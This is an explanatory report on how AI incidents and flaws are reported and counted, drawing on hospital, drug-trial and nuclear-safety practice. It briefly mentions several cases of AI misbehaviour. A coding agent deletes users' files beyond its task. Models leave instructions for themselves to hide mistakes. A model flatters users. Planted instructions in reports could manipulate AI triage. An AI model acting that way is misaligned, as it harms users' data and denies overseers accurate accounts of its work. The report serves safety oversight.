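In software security, coordinated disclosure means that a researcher reports a flaw privately, the affected companies fix it, and the details are then published. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2025 for something similar in AI. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe several earlier steps in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The idea's supporters first called for legal protection for researchers acting in good faith and for disclosure rules that cover safety problems as well as security ones. They then tested the idea with hundreds of red-teamers at DEF CON, a hacking conference, before working out the infrastructure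 it would need.

The best argument for sharing reports among developers is that an attack on one company's model is likely to work on another's. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. A researcher who reports the flaw to only one leaves the other eleven exposed, and there is little evidence that developers pass such reports on to competitors.

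FLARE-AI, released as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, is meant to reduce this to one form. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing such evidence may be a crime. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. The system then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients. The reporter can choose who receives the file or just download it, and FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

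Few organisations have so far agreed to receive reports directly, so most reporters would still have to deliver the file themselves. The designers have tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs. The system also doesn't produce filings for regulators. Even a complete version would only get a report recorded in more places, and each recipient would still have to decide whether to use it in an assessment.

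### Looking for patterns across many reports

A disclosure system handles flaws one at a time, while *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking at many small complaints together. People affected by a particular system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to an action decided in advance. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system or an outside body. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI collects ChatGPT transcripts from users and restores the previous version of the model if reports show widespread dangerous flattery.

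Suppose the invented coding company normally gets three reports a month of deletions outside the project folder, then gets twelve in the month after an update. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, a month with twelve or more would happen by chance about once in 14,000 months. The company could agree beforehand to investigate any month with more than eight. Repeated, low-value harms that fall below legal thresholds could then prompt an investigation even if no single report were serious enough to justify one.

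The jump could still come from late reports of older incidents. If a well-known developer posts about losing his files, people who lost theirs months ago may decide to write in. The administrator would therefore need to record when each event happened as well as when the report arrived.

Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Anthropic's Clio is similar in that it groups large batches of conversations with Claude to find unexpected uses. But it works from conversations in general, so it can miss what users consider harmful. A user's complaint about lost files may also depend on things that never appear in the conversation.

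### A reporting system run by government

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues call for the US government to collect reports of AI "adverse events", as it already does for drugs and vehicles. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and recommend two tiers. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Users and businesses could voluntarily report anything less serious, with some legal protection. Existing agencies would handle cases in their own fields, so a failure in an AI medical device would go to the drug and device regulator.

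They would start with narrow criteria to avoid swamping the system with minor reports, and they expect the criteria to change as regulators learn. At least at first, this conflicts with GovAI's recommendation to make near-miss reports mandatory. The July deletions would fall into the voluntary tier. This is acceptable if many users report, but hospitals have found that voluntary systems tend to miss many events.

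A government system would also give regulators evidence that doesn't depend on what developers choose to disclose. That matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't see what happens on other people's machines. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, including the companies that build agents from these models.

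### What the public databases contain

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone through a public queue and relies heavily on news articles. It also displays automatic classifications of 988 incidents under a scheme from MIT. These are only part of the database, since the wiki episode is number 1668.

| Risk domain | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 |
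| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 |
| Misinformation | 109 |
| Privacy and security | 76 |

Of the 261 incidents in the system safety domain, 253 concern a lack of capability or robustness, meaning that a system failed to work reliably. At most eight fall into the domain's other categories, which include AI pursuing its own goals and AI possessing dangerous capabilities. Only 22 of all 988 incidents happened before a system's release. A developer looking for evidence on the risks in its safety framework would therefore find little here, partly because much of that evidence comes from internal tests that reporters can't see.

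The OECD's monitor is more automated. It collects AI-related news from around the world, and an AI model writes the summaries and labels. Its entry on the July deletions, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, correctly classes them as an incident and the harm as economic. But it lists the system's task as "content generation", although the damage came from commands that an agent ran. It also says the incidents affected "users globally", when the press had named three developers. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

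MIT's incident tracker uses language models to sort reports from the AI Incident Database under five schemes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how well this works. Two expert reviewers separately classified ten incidents, then resolved their differences to reach a consensus. The researchers compared eight models' classifications with that consensus.

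Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement on ratings with a natural order, such as severity. It is one minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, with each disagreement weighted by the square of the distance between the two ratings. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Before conferring, the two reviewers scored 0.31 on severity of harm, so their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. They scored 0.56 on the EU AI Act's risk levels, and four of the eight models scored below zero on those levels against the consensus.

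The researchers then clarified the instructions on EU risk levels, after which Claude Opus 4.6 equalled or exceeded the reviewers' agreement under all five schemes. This is encouraging but rather weak evidence, because the researchers had developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents, and in three schemes a single incident shifts exact agreement by ten percentage points. Human agreement on severity is also an easy standard to meet, because the reviewers agreed so little. The tracker is probably good enough for finding cases by topic, but a risk owner shouldn't copy its severity ratings into a register. The Initiative plans a larger study that sets aside some incidents for checking.

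### Why the reports don't give a rate

User reports are useful for finding failures that nobody had thought to test for, but they can't show how often a failure happens. Sottiaux said the deletions occur "extremely rarely", but didn't say how many sessions there were. If "a handful" means five, the rate could be one in 10,000 sessions or one in ten million, depending on that total.

An incident rate also depends on which sessions are counted. Suppose the invented company's agent deletes personal files three times in 100,000 sessions, and all three deletions happen among the 2,000 sessions with full access. The overall rate is 3 in 100,000, but the rate for users with full access is 150 in 100,000, which is 50 times as high. A register that listed only the overall rate would make a serious problem for some customers look negligible.

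Press coverage also favours striking cases with well-known victims. Shumer's complaint brought him an offer of help from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which few customers could expect. Dai and colleagues make a related point about the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI noticed partly because so many people posted about it. Social media will mostly reveal problems that people want to share, and a subtle spreadsheet error is unlikely to attract much attention there. Estimates of how many events go unreported can partly correct for this.

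Details can also change when a report is retold. Sottiaux said that the deletions "most commonly" occurred in full-access mode without protections. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed this to "almost always". A reader relying on Techzine's version would underestimate the risk to users who had kept the protections on.

### False, duplicate and malicious reports

Some reports will be wrong about the cause. Mediafax reports that Lemos at first blamed Shumer's loss on overly broad permissions, and changed his mind only when the model wiped his own database. A screenshot helps, but it can be faked, and a model's apology for a mistake isn't reliable evidence of what it did. Some posts about GPT-4o came from people deliberately trying to provoke it. Those outputs are real evidence about capability, but counting them as ordinary use would exaggerate the model's propensity.

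Reports that look alike may describe the same incident or separate ones, so they need to be checked before any are deleted. If one user sends the same report to a dozen organisations, the twelve records describe one incident. But when a faulty update causes a dozen users to lose files, there are twelve incidents with one cause. A risk owner needs the number of incidents to estimate harm and the number of causes to decide what to repair. The date, software version and conversation ID are usually enough to distinguish the two cases, although an anonymous report may lack a conversation ID.

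Malicious reporting has received less attention. *FLARE-AI* warns that people could abuse a system that sends reports to many recipients. It also warns that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason not to keep copies of reports. A company might also file false complaints to damage a competitor. As more organisations use language models to sort incoming reports, someone could hide instructions in a report to lower its priority or raise another's.

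Requiring proof from every reporter would stop some of this, but it would also deter the programmer who lost her documents and doesn't know how to export a log. It would be better to accept her report with few questions, mark it as unconfirmed, and check it against the developer's logs if she permits it. The risk owner can then count confirmed and unconfirmed reports separately, and investigate if the unconfirmed count grows quickly.

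## How hospitals and drug trials record incidents, and how many they miss

Hospital staff keep a chart on every patient, whether or not anything goes wrong, so researchers can find incidents that nobody reported. They pick charts at random, look for signs of harm, and check how much of that harm staff also reported. In the four samples described below, hospitals' own systems caught between 1% and 35% of events. AI developers hold logs that could support the same kind of study, but none appears to have published one.

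### An adverse event record, field by field

Drug trials generally keep more structured records than hospital reporting systems. The International Council for Harmonisation, where drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common rules, defines an adverse event as any unwelcome medical occurrence in a trial participant, whether or not the drug caused it. The table shows how a trial might record a patient who faints after starting a new blood pressure drug. The last column fills in the same fields for the invented coding agent.

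| Field | What it records | Invented trial entry | Equivalent for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | What happened, in standard terms | Fainted at home and broke a wrist | Deleted the user's documents folder |
| Time | When it began, relative to treatment | Day 12, two hours after the morning dose | 14 minutes into the session, two days after a model update |
| Severity | Intensity | Moderate | 3,100 files deleted |
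| Seriousness | Whether the consequences meet a fixed list | Serious, because she spent a night in hospital | Serious, if the company's list includes permanent loss of data |
| Suspected cause | Whether the treatment could reasonably have caused it | Reasonable possibility | Reasonable possibility; the user had also granted full access |
| Expectedness | Whether the product's safety document already lists it | Unexpected; the document lists dizziness but not fainting | Unexpected; the system card mentions only deletions inside the project |
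| Outcome | The situation at last contact | No further fainting; wrist healing | 2,600 files restored from a backup |
| Follow-up | What staff did next | Halved the dose and checked her blood pressure a week later | Repeated the task on a copy of the folder |

Severity is how intense an event was, while seriousness depends on its consequences. An event is serious if it kills the patient, threatens her life, puts her in hospital or keeps her there longer, disables her, or causes a birth defect. A severe headache that passes at home isn't serious, but a mild heart attack that needs a hospital bed is. Similarly, an AI agent that deletes 50,000 temporary files nobody needs does less harm than one that deletes the only copy of a thesis.

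Whether an event counts as expected depends on a reference document that lists the drug's known reactions. An event that is more severe or more specific than the listed reaction still counts as unexpected. For an AI model, the system card could serve as the reference document. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 warned that the model sometimes exceeded users' intentions. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would probably still have had to class the loss of a user's whole home folder as unexpected. A company could no longer dismiss a worse case just because it already knew about that kind of behaviour.

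These fields also determine how quickly the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, must report an event to regulators. The sponsor normally has 15 days if the event is serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug, or seven if it is also fatal or life-threatening.

Hospital forms are usually simpler. According to Vincent (2007), in *Incident reporting and patient safety*, they typically hold basic clinical details and a brief description, sometimes with a list of incidents that staff should always report. Reports on short forms can still be incomplete or misclassified. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* examined the 81 surgical incidents that staff at a Scottish teaching hospital had put in the most serious category over more than five years. Vital information was missing from 31 of them, and 19 did not meet the hospital's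 criteria for that category. A risk owner who copied such ratings into a register would overstate some risks, so a second person should check the severity field before anyone relies on it.

### Why trials judge the cause last

Trial staff record every adverse event before anyone decides whether the drug caused it, because someone who sees a single case often cannot judge the cause well.

Suppose a trial gives 1,000 people a new painkiller and another 1,000 a placebo. Over a year, 30 people in the first group and 15 in the second have heart attacks. Most of the patients are over 60, and each doctor sees only one or two cases, which look like ordinary heart disease. If doctors recorded only the events they blamed on the drug, they might record none of the 45. Because doctors record every heart attack, a statistician can compare the groups. If the drug had no effect, a gap at least this large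 would arise by chance about 4% of the time, which is enough to justify a closer look.

It is easy to make the same mistake with AI agents. When Matt Shumer lost files, for example, another developer at first blamed overly broad permissions. Support staff who made that assumption might close the ticket as user error and leave it out of the incident log. If they log it first and leave the cause open, an analyst can later check whether deletions became more common after an update. An A/B test would give the best comparison, because the agent's developer randomly assigns customers to the old or new version, much as a trial assigns patients.

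But drug trials also ask every participant about adverse events at scheduled visits. An A/B test that waits for complaints could miss most of the harm in both groups. It could also mislead if one version's mistakes were easier to notice than the other's.

### How the NHS decides what to investigate

England's National Health Service has recently changed how it records incidents and how it responds to them. Its earlier national database, the National Reporting and Learning System, collected over a million reports a year but few from some parts of the service. According to *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?*, general practices reported only 8,383 incidents in the year to September 2017, roughly one per practice.

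NHS England has replaced that database with a service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. Staff can use it to record incidents, risks that haven't yet led to an incident, examples of good care, and poor outcomes whose cause is unclear. The last category gives hospitals some of the benefit of the drug-trial approach, because a nurse can record that a patient did unexpectedly badly without claiming that anyone made a mistake.

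A separate policy, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework of 2022, governs how organisations respond to incidents. Under the previous policy, an incident that met the definition of "serious" normally led to an investigation. Now each organisation studies its own incidents, complaints and other data to decide which kinds of event it will investigate in depth, and publishes its decisions in a plan. It can use a quicker method for other events, such as a structured discussion among the staff involved. Some events still require a full investigation, including deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care.

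Suppose a hospital has already investigated 30 falls and is fitting better lighting and alarms. Under the framework, it can decide not to investigate the 31st in depth because it would learn little. The report has still been weighed on the four-part scale, since the hospital made a reasoned decision about a known risk. AI developers with tens of thousands of cases will have to make similar choices, and a published plan would let outsiders see which kinds of incident they had chosen not to investigate in depth. The danger is that staff may mistake a new problem for a known one. OpenAI did something like this when it treated its agents' activity on a German wiki as another example of known behaviour.

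### What reviewers found in the charts

Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, studied a random sample of admissions to one large English hospital. Trained nurses screened each record against 18 criteria, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned return to the operating theatre. Doctors then read the 448 records that met at least one criterion and decided whether an incident had occurred. They also read some of the records that met none, to see what the screening missed.

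Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, studied three American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. Reviewers checked patients' charts for clues, or "triggers", such as a patient receiving an antidote or a doctor abruptly stopping a medicine. When they found one, they searched the rest of the chart for harm, and a physician had to confirm each finding.

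The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did two national studies of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Reviewers first found harm in a random sample of patients' charts. Investigators then asked each hospital whether it had captured those events. HHS OIG published the first study as *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) and the second, which used a later sample, as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* and a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025).

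| Study | Sample | Events counted | Caught by the hospital's system | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sari and colleagues | 1,006 admissions, January to May 2004 | 324 incidents, harmful or not | 54 | 17% |
| Classen and colleagues | 795 patients, October 2004 | 393 harmful events | 4 | 1% |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | 780 patients, October 2008 | 293 harmful events | 40 | 14% |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | 770 patients, October 2018 | 266 harmful events | 94 | 35%, with another 16% unclear |

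The 1% figure is probably too low to apply generally. Classen and colleagues counted any physical injury from medical care that needed extra monitoring or treatment, including unpreventable complications. The counts for the three detection methods also add up to the total of 393, so the study seems to have credited each event to only one method. If it credited events found by both staff and the trigger tool to the tool alone, the 1% understates the share that staff reported. Still, in a more thorough review at one of the hospitals, voluntary reports identified none of the patients who had suffered harm, while the trigger tool identified 94.9% of them.

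A single study can also produce several capture rates, depending on which incidents are counted. Sari and colleagues' total includes 127 events, such as unplanned readmissions, that not every organisation expects staff to report, and the reporting system caught none of them. It also missed all 44 infections, which some hospitals log elsewhere. The system caught 39% of the 139 incidents that staff were always supposed to report. It caught 56% of falls but only 29% of drug problems.

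Even the 39% is probably an overestimate, because the 139 incidents exclude any that both methods missed. The overlap between the methods gives another estimate. Chart reviewers found 118 of the 139, and staff had reported 33 of those, or 28%. This would be a fair estimate of the capture rate if reviewers were equally likely to find reported and unreported incidents. But a nurse who fills in an incident form may also write a fuller note in the chart, which would make reported incidents easier for reviewers to find and the true rate lower than 28%.

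The rise from 14% to at least 35% in the inspector general's studies compares two different measures. The first covers only incident reporting systems, while the second also includes other ways hospitals look for harm. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Hospitals may therefore have improved mainly by searching for harm themselves, without staff becoming much more likely to report it.

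There is little sign that people report serious events more reliably than minor ones. In the English hospital, the reporting system picked up six of the 110 admissions in which an incident harmed the patient. All 21 incidents that only the reporting system found were minor. The inspector general found in 2012 that hospitals had captured two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. In the severity figures that American Medical News (2011) reprinted from Classen and colleagues, voluntary reports covered none of the eight deaths.

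Drug reactions show a broadly similar pattern once a medicine is on the market and regulators depend on doctors and others to report them. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared these spontaneous reports with more thorough counts. The median study found that 94% of reactions went unreported. In some studies of general practice, doctors failed to report 80% of serious reactions, compared with 95% of all reactions. Hospital studies found no such difference.

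These percentages should not be applied to an AI developer's support desk. A customer who loses her files has a stronger motive to complain than a busy nurse has to report a pressure ulcer, but she may not notice if the agent changes a figure in a spreadsheet without telling her. The medical results still show that an organisation can have a working reporting system, encourage people to use it, and remain unaware of most of the harm.

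### Why staff don't report

*Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that punitive workplaces, heavy workloads and a lack of feedback put staff off reporting. The inspector general's studies suggest that a more basic problem is how staff define harm.

In 2012, hospital administrators judged that staff probably had not considered 62% of all the events reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. The administrators' explanations for the 62% included that there was no obvious error, that the outcome was a known side effect, and that such events happen all the time. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events related to catheters, a common source of infection. These explanations are somewhat speculative, since administrators were guessing at other people's reasoning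 two years later. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that staff in the later study similarly did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and described them as known complications or side effects.

A familiar failure can matter more to a risk estimate than a strange one, because it happens more often. If the coding company's engineers all know that the agent sometimes deletes the wrong folder, they may stop reporting it, and the risk owner could take the lack of reports as a sign of improvement. A written list of events to report would help. The inspector general recommended one for hospitals in 2012, and in 2025 was still asking federal agencies to agree on definitions of harm.

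Even clearly defined incidents can go unreported. According to a study listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page, American nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that seriously injured residents and put them in hospital. It would be hard to mistake these falls for a normal part of care. Incidents can also go unreported when the law requires a report. According to the 2025 memo, 15 of the 94 events that hospitals had captured were subject to federal or state reporting rules, but hospitals had reported only five of them. In some cases, hospitals wrongly believed that the event did not meet the criteria.

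### What trials record but journals leave out

Researchers can record adverse events carefully during a trial and still leave them out of the published article. This is the closest medical parallel to a system card that omits what testers saw. In both cases, the organisation that made the product often holds the full record and decides how much to publish.

*Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 evaluations that compared published accounts of medical studies with unpublished ones, such as reports held by companies or regulators. When versions of the same studies were compared, a median of 46% of the published documents contained information on adverse events, against 95% of the unpublished ones. In the 11 evaluations that counted individual events, a reader with only the published versions would have missed between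 43% and 100% of the events, with a median of 64%.

The missing events had less effect on overall conclusions than one might expect from these figures. Golder and colleagues found 20 pooled analyses that researchers had run both with and without unpublished data. Adding the unpublished data made 15 of the estimates more precise, but in most cases it didn't markedly change whether the treatment appeared harmful. So a risk rating that leaves out raw incident data isn't necessarily wrong, but outsiders can only find out if someone eventually compares it with a rating that includes the data.

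Part of the difference comes from the format. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared 202 trials' entries in the US government's trial registry with the journal articles about the same trials. The registry entries gave all serious adverse events for each treatment group in 99% of the trials, and the articles did so in 63%. The registry has a set table for these events, whereas journal authors choose what to include. In 15% of the trials, the article reported only adverse events with a statistically significant difference between groups. This tends to leave out rare harms, because most trials are too small for a difference in rare events to reach significance.

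In some fields, many studies don't report whether anyone was harmed. *Harms of massage in persons with cancer or receiving treatment for cancer* covers 63 intervention studies, 34 of which reported nothing about adverse events. Readers of those 34 can't tell whether no one was harmed or the researchers didn't check. Of the other 29, only one gave explicit information on severity, and none covered seriousness.

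CONSORT is a set of reporting guidelines that many medical journals ask trial authors to follow. Its 2022 guidance on harms adds them to the main checklist, so that authors report harms alongside benefits. Authors should explain how they looked for harms, including whether they asked every participant or waited for people to volunteer information. They should also give results for each group and say so when they observed no events.

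A system card could follow the same rules in a few lines. The coding company might write that 40 employees used the new agent for three weeks, that it asked each of them every Friday about unwanted actions, and that they described nine, none of which involved deletions outside the project folder. Readers could give the absence of such deletions some weight because they would know that the company had asked. With a line on testers' impressions, the public would have known before the launch of GPT-4o's flattering update that some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off. A checklist makes omissions easier to spot, though it can't ensure that a developer is honest.

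Golder and colleagues could measure what was missing from journal articles because researchers had obtained fuller documents from outside the journals, but outsiders normally have nothing to compare with a system card. Embedded evaluators with access to the incident log could make the comparison, and could publish the result if their terms allowed it.

### Macrae's objection to counting

Carl Macrae, who studies safety in healthcare and other industries, thinks hospitals have misunderstood what incident reports are for. He argued in 2015 that healthcare had copied aviation's collections of reports without the investigations that made them useful. He sees a report as a brief and often inaccurate signal that something deserves a closer look, and thinks its value depends on whether people then investigate and change how they work.

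Macrae argues against counting reports because the number depends on people's willingness to report as well as on how many incidents occur. If reports of medication errors fall by half, the hospital may have become safer, or nurses may have got tired of filling in the form. More reports aren't always better either. If staff keep reporting the same fault, they are willing to speak up, but the hospital is evidently failing to fix it. Nevertheless, regulators in England have used reporting data to assess how safe hospitals are, according to *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015).

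Macrae also thinks bias in reporting can be useful. If a safety team draws attention to a worrying problem, staff will notice more cases of it and the count will rise. The count then becomes unreliable for tracking trends, but investigators have more cases to study. He would therefore ask for less detail on the form and put the effort into the investigation.

*Opportunities for incident reporting*, a letter replying to Macrae, agrees that simply collecting more reports is the wrong aim. Its writers had analysed more than 50,000 free-text reports from general practice and similar services, and they think targeted analysis of such reports can produce lessons. Their disagreement with Macrae is fairly mild, since both want people to look closely at selected cases.

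Hospitals can both investigate incidents and count them, because chart review can supply the rate that reports can't. Suppose medication error reports fall from 40 to 20 a month, while regular reviews of randomly chosen charts keep finding the same number of errors per 100 patients. Staff have then become half as likely to report errors, and care is no safer. If the reviews also find half as many errors, care has become safer. Sari and colleagues recommended that hospitals consider routinely reviewing samples of charts for roughly this reason.

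*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* notes that chart review is slow and expensive, that it doesn't provide information in real time, and that reviewers often can't ask the people involved for more detail. Staff who were present can describe a confusing label or missing equipment that nobody recorded in the chart. The administrators the inspector general interviewed valued staff reports for this kind of insight, even though most knew the counts were too low.

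The inspector general's figures also support Macrae's main complaint. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events they had captured and changed a policy after five, fewer than 2% of the 293 harmful events. In the later study, the inspector general had enough information to trace 48 captured events, and hospitals had investigated 17 of them. A hospital that doubled its capture rate but investigated no more cases would know about more of its problems without necessarily fixing any of them.

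In an AI risk register, these two kinds of evidence belong in different columns. An investigation of one deletion can explain how the agent reached the wrong folder and what would stop it, which helps the risk's owner write the risk description and the response. The likelihood column needs a rate, which the owner should take from a sample of sessions or from reports corrected for the measured share of incidents they capture.

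### What carries over to AI logs

Developers could adopt most of the trial record without much difficulty. A support system could include separate fields for severity and seriousness, a judgement of whether the event was expected, based on the system card, and a rule to log events before deciding on their cause. AI logs can also hold every command an agent ran, with exact times, whereas a nurse can chart only what she noticed and had time to record. An engineer can also rerun the same task on the same model, which a doctor can't do with a patient.

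Simple random sampling would work much less well for AI incidents, because many of them are rare. Classen and colleagues found 49 harmful events per 100 admissions, so 795 charts gave them hundreds to study. If the invented agent deletes files outside the project folder in 3 sessions per 100,000, a reviewer who read 795 random sessions would expect to find about 0.02 such sessions. She would need to read more than 300,000 to expect ten.

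With the trigger method, software could search all 100,000 sessions in a month for clues, such as a delete command aimed outside the project folder, an attempt to restore files from a backup, or a user asking what the agent has done. Suppose it flags 400 sessions and reviewers confirm 12 deletions. If users had reported three of these, the estimated capture rate would be 25%.

The reviewers should also read some of the sessions that the software didn't flag, as Sari and colleagues' doctors did with charts that nurses hadn't flagged. But a small sample can easily miss rare incidents. If the reviewers found no deletions in 1,000 unflagged sessions, the true rate among such sessions could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, or about 300 missed deletions that month. Well-chosen triggers make that many unlikely, but the company would need a much larger sample to rule it out.

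Other features of medicine carry over less well:

- **Consequences.** A hospital chart often shows whether the patient recovered. A session log shows that the agent deleted a folder, but not whether the user had a backup. The developer would have to contact a sample of users to fill in the outcome field.
- **Coverage.** Hospitals keep charts on all their patients, but developers have no logs from customers with no-storage agreements or from open-weight models that people run themselves.
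- **Stability.** A drug has the same composition throughout a trial, while a developer may change a model's instructions or the software around it every week. A capture rate measured in March may be out of date by June, particularly if the company has moved its feedback button.
- **Fear of blame.** Hospital staff may be reporting their own mistakes or a colleague's. AI customers mostly report someone else's product, so fear probably deters them less. It could still deter the developer's own employees.

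Doctors and nurses write the charts, and some will describe their own errors vaguely. An AI agent can also leave a misleading account of its work, as OpenAI found when models wrote themselves instructions to hide mistakes. Reviewers should therefore rely on the commands that the surrounding software recorded, and use the model's own summary only to decide where to look.

A developer should also avoid using the same AI monitor to file incident reports and to pick sessions for review. The monitor could miss the same incidents both times, which would make the measured capture rate too high. The medical studies avoided much of this problem because reviewers worked from the charts and didn't depend on the incident forms. A developer could get similar independence by having people choose the triggers and read the sessions, or by having an outside evaluator do both.

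## How nuclear power, aviation and device makers put incidents into risk estimates

Hospitals mainly use incident reports to decide what to investigate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also uses them to calculate risk. Its analysts enter a reported event into a mathematical model of the plant to find the probability that the event would have damaged the reactor core. AI developers' published assessments mostly lack this step. For example, when Anthropic considered the incidents of summer 2026, it raised a rating from "very low" to "low" without giving a number for either.

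### From an event report to a probability

A serious nuclear accident usually takes several failures. For example, a pipe breaks, an emergency pump doesn't start, and the operators can't find another way to cool the fuel. A precursor is an event that includes some of these failures but doesn't damage the reactor core. In 1978, a committee that had reviewed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) main study of reactor risk recommended that the agency analyse such events as they occurred. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

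The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. A national laboratory screens the event reports that plant owners send in. It keeps those that meet fixed criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a backup generator, and discards about 85%.
2. An analyst makes a quick calculation for each remaining report, using pessimistic assumptions. If even these give a very small risk, the case can end there.
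3. Otherwise, the analyst changes the NRC's computer model of that plant to match the event. A pump that failed gets a failure probability of 1, and a damaged one gets a higher probability than usual.
4. The analyst runs the model, then considers whether the operators could have repaired the failures or worked around them.
5. A second analyst checks the work. If the event counts as a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the analysis.

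If an event could itself have started an accident, as a loss of outside power can, the model gives the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the event would have led to core damage. If equipment was broken but the plant never needed it, the model gives the increase in the probability of core damage over the time it was broken.

An event normally counts as a precursor if this figure is at least one in a million. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000, and includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress. The analysis covers all equipment that was out of service at the time, including equipment shut down for planned maintenance, so it doesn't depend on anyone being at fault.

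The threshold is higher for some events that shut a reactor down. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the reactor at the Waterford plant. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the conditional probability of core damage at 6 in a million. Waterford's threshold for such events was 18 in a million, the risk from a lasting loss of its ordinary cooling, so the fire did not count as a precursor. The NRC still weighed the incident report, in the sense of the four-part scale used here, and its reasoning is public.

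Plant owners filed 165 event reports in 2024. The screeners discarded 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. The NRC identified a tenth through an inspection after a generator failure for which the plant had filed no event report.

The results also show the weakness of simply counting incidents, which gives each one the same weight. The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk.

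### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant inspected the nozzles that pass through the head of the reactor vessel and found that three leaked. One came loose during repair. Corrosion had opened a cavity in the steel around it, leaving only the stainless steel lining to hold in the coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The crack in that nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

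Two more faults came to light that autumn. Loose material could have clogged the emergency sump, a pit from which pumps draw water to cool the fuel after a leak. Debris in that water could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. The vessel had not burst, so the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) calculated how much the three faults together had raised the risk of core damage over one year.

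The most dangerous sequence starts with a large break in the vessel head. The table compares the numbers in the NRC's standard model of the plant with the ones its analysts used for that year.

| Step in the sequence | Standard model | Davis-Besse, 2001–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| A large break occurs during the year | 0.000005 | 0.03 |
| The sump then fails | 0.00005 | 0.2 |
| The operators can't recover from the sump failure | No separate step | 0.8 |

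Multiplying the last column gives 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048. The model used a slightly lower hourly rate for the break and gave 0.0044 for this sequence.

A medium-sized break added about 0.0009. The analysts put the chance of such a break at 0.015 over the year and assumed the high-pressure pumps would fail. The operators would then have had to cool the reactor quickly enough to use the low-pressure pumps, and their chance of failing to do so was 6% in the model.

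The total risk of core damage across all the sequences was 0.0062, compared with about 0.00006 in an ordinary year, so the faults had raised it roughly a hundredfold. The increase of about 6 in 1,000 was six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

The faults were much more dangerous together than separately. The NRC estimated that the damaged head alone would have added about 6 in 10,000, the sump about 1 in a million and the pumps about 3 in a million. The sum of these is only a tenth of the estimate for the faults together. A clogged sump matters little if the vessel is sound, because the plant is unlikely to need it. The hole in the head made a large leak much more likely, and the other faults would have made such a leak harder to control.

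The NRC calls faults that overlap in time "windowed events", and its analysts search up to a year of the plant's other reports for them. An AI developer could easily do the same. If the leaders handling OpenAI's July outage had searched the previous two months for related reports, they would have had a much better chance of connecting the outage with the agents' message board.

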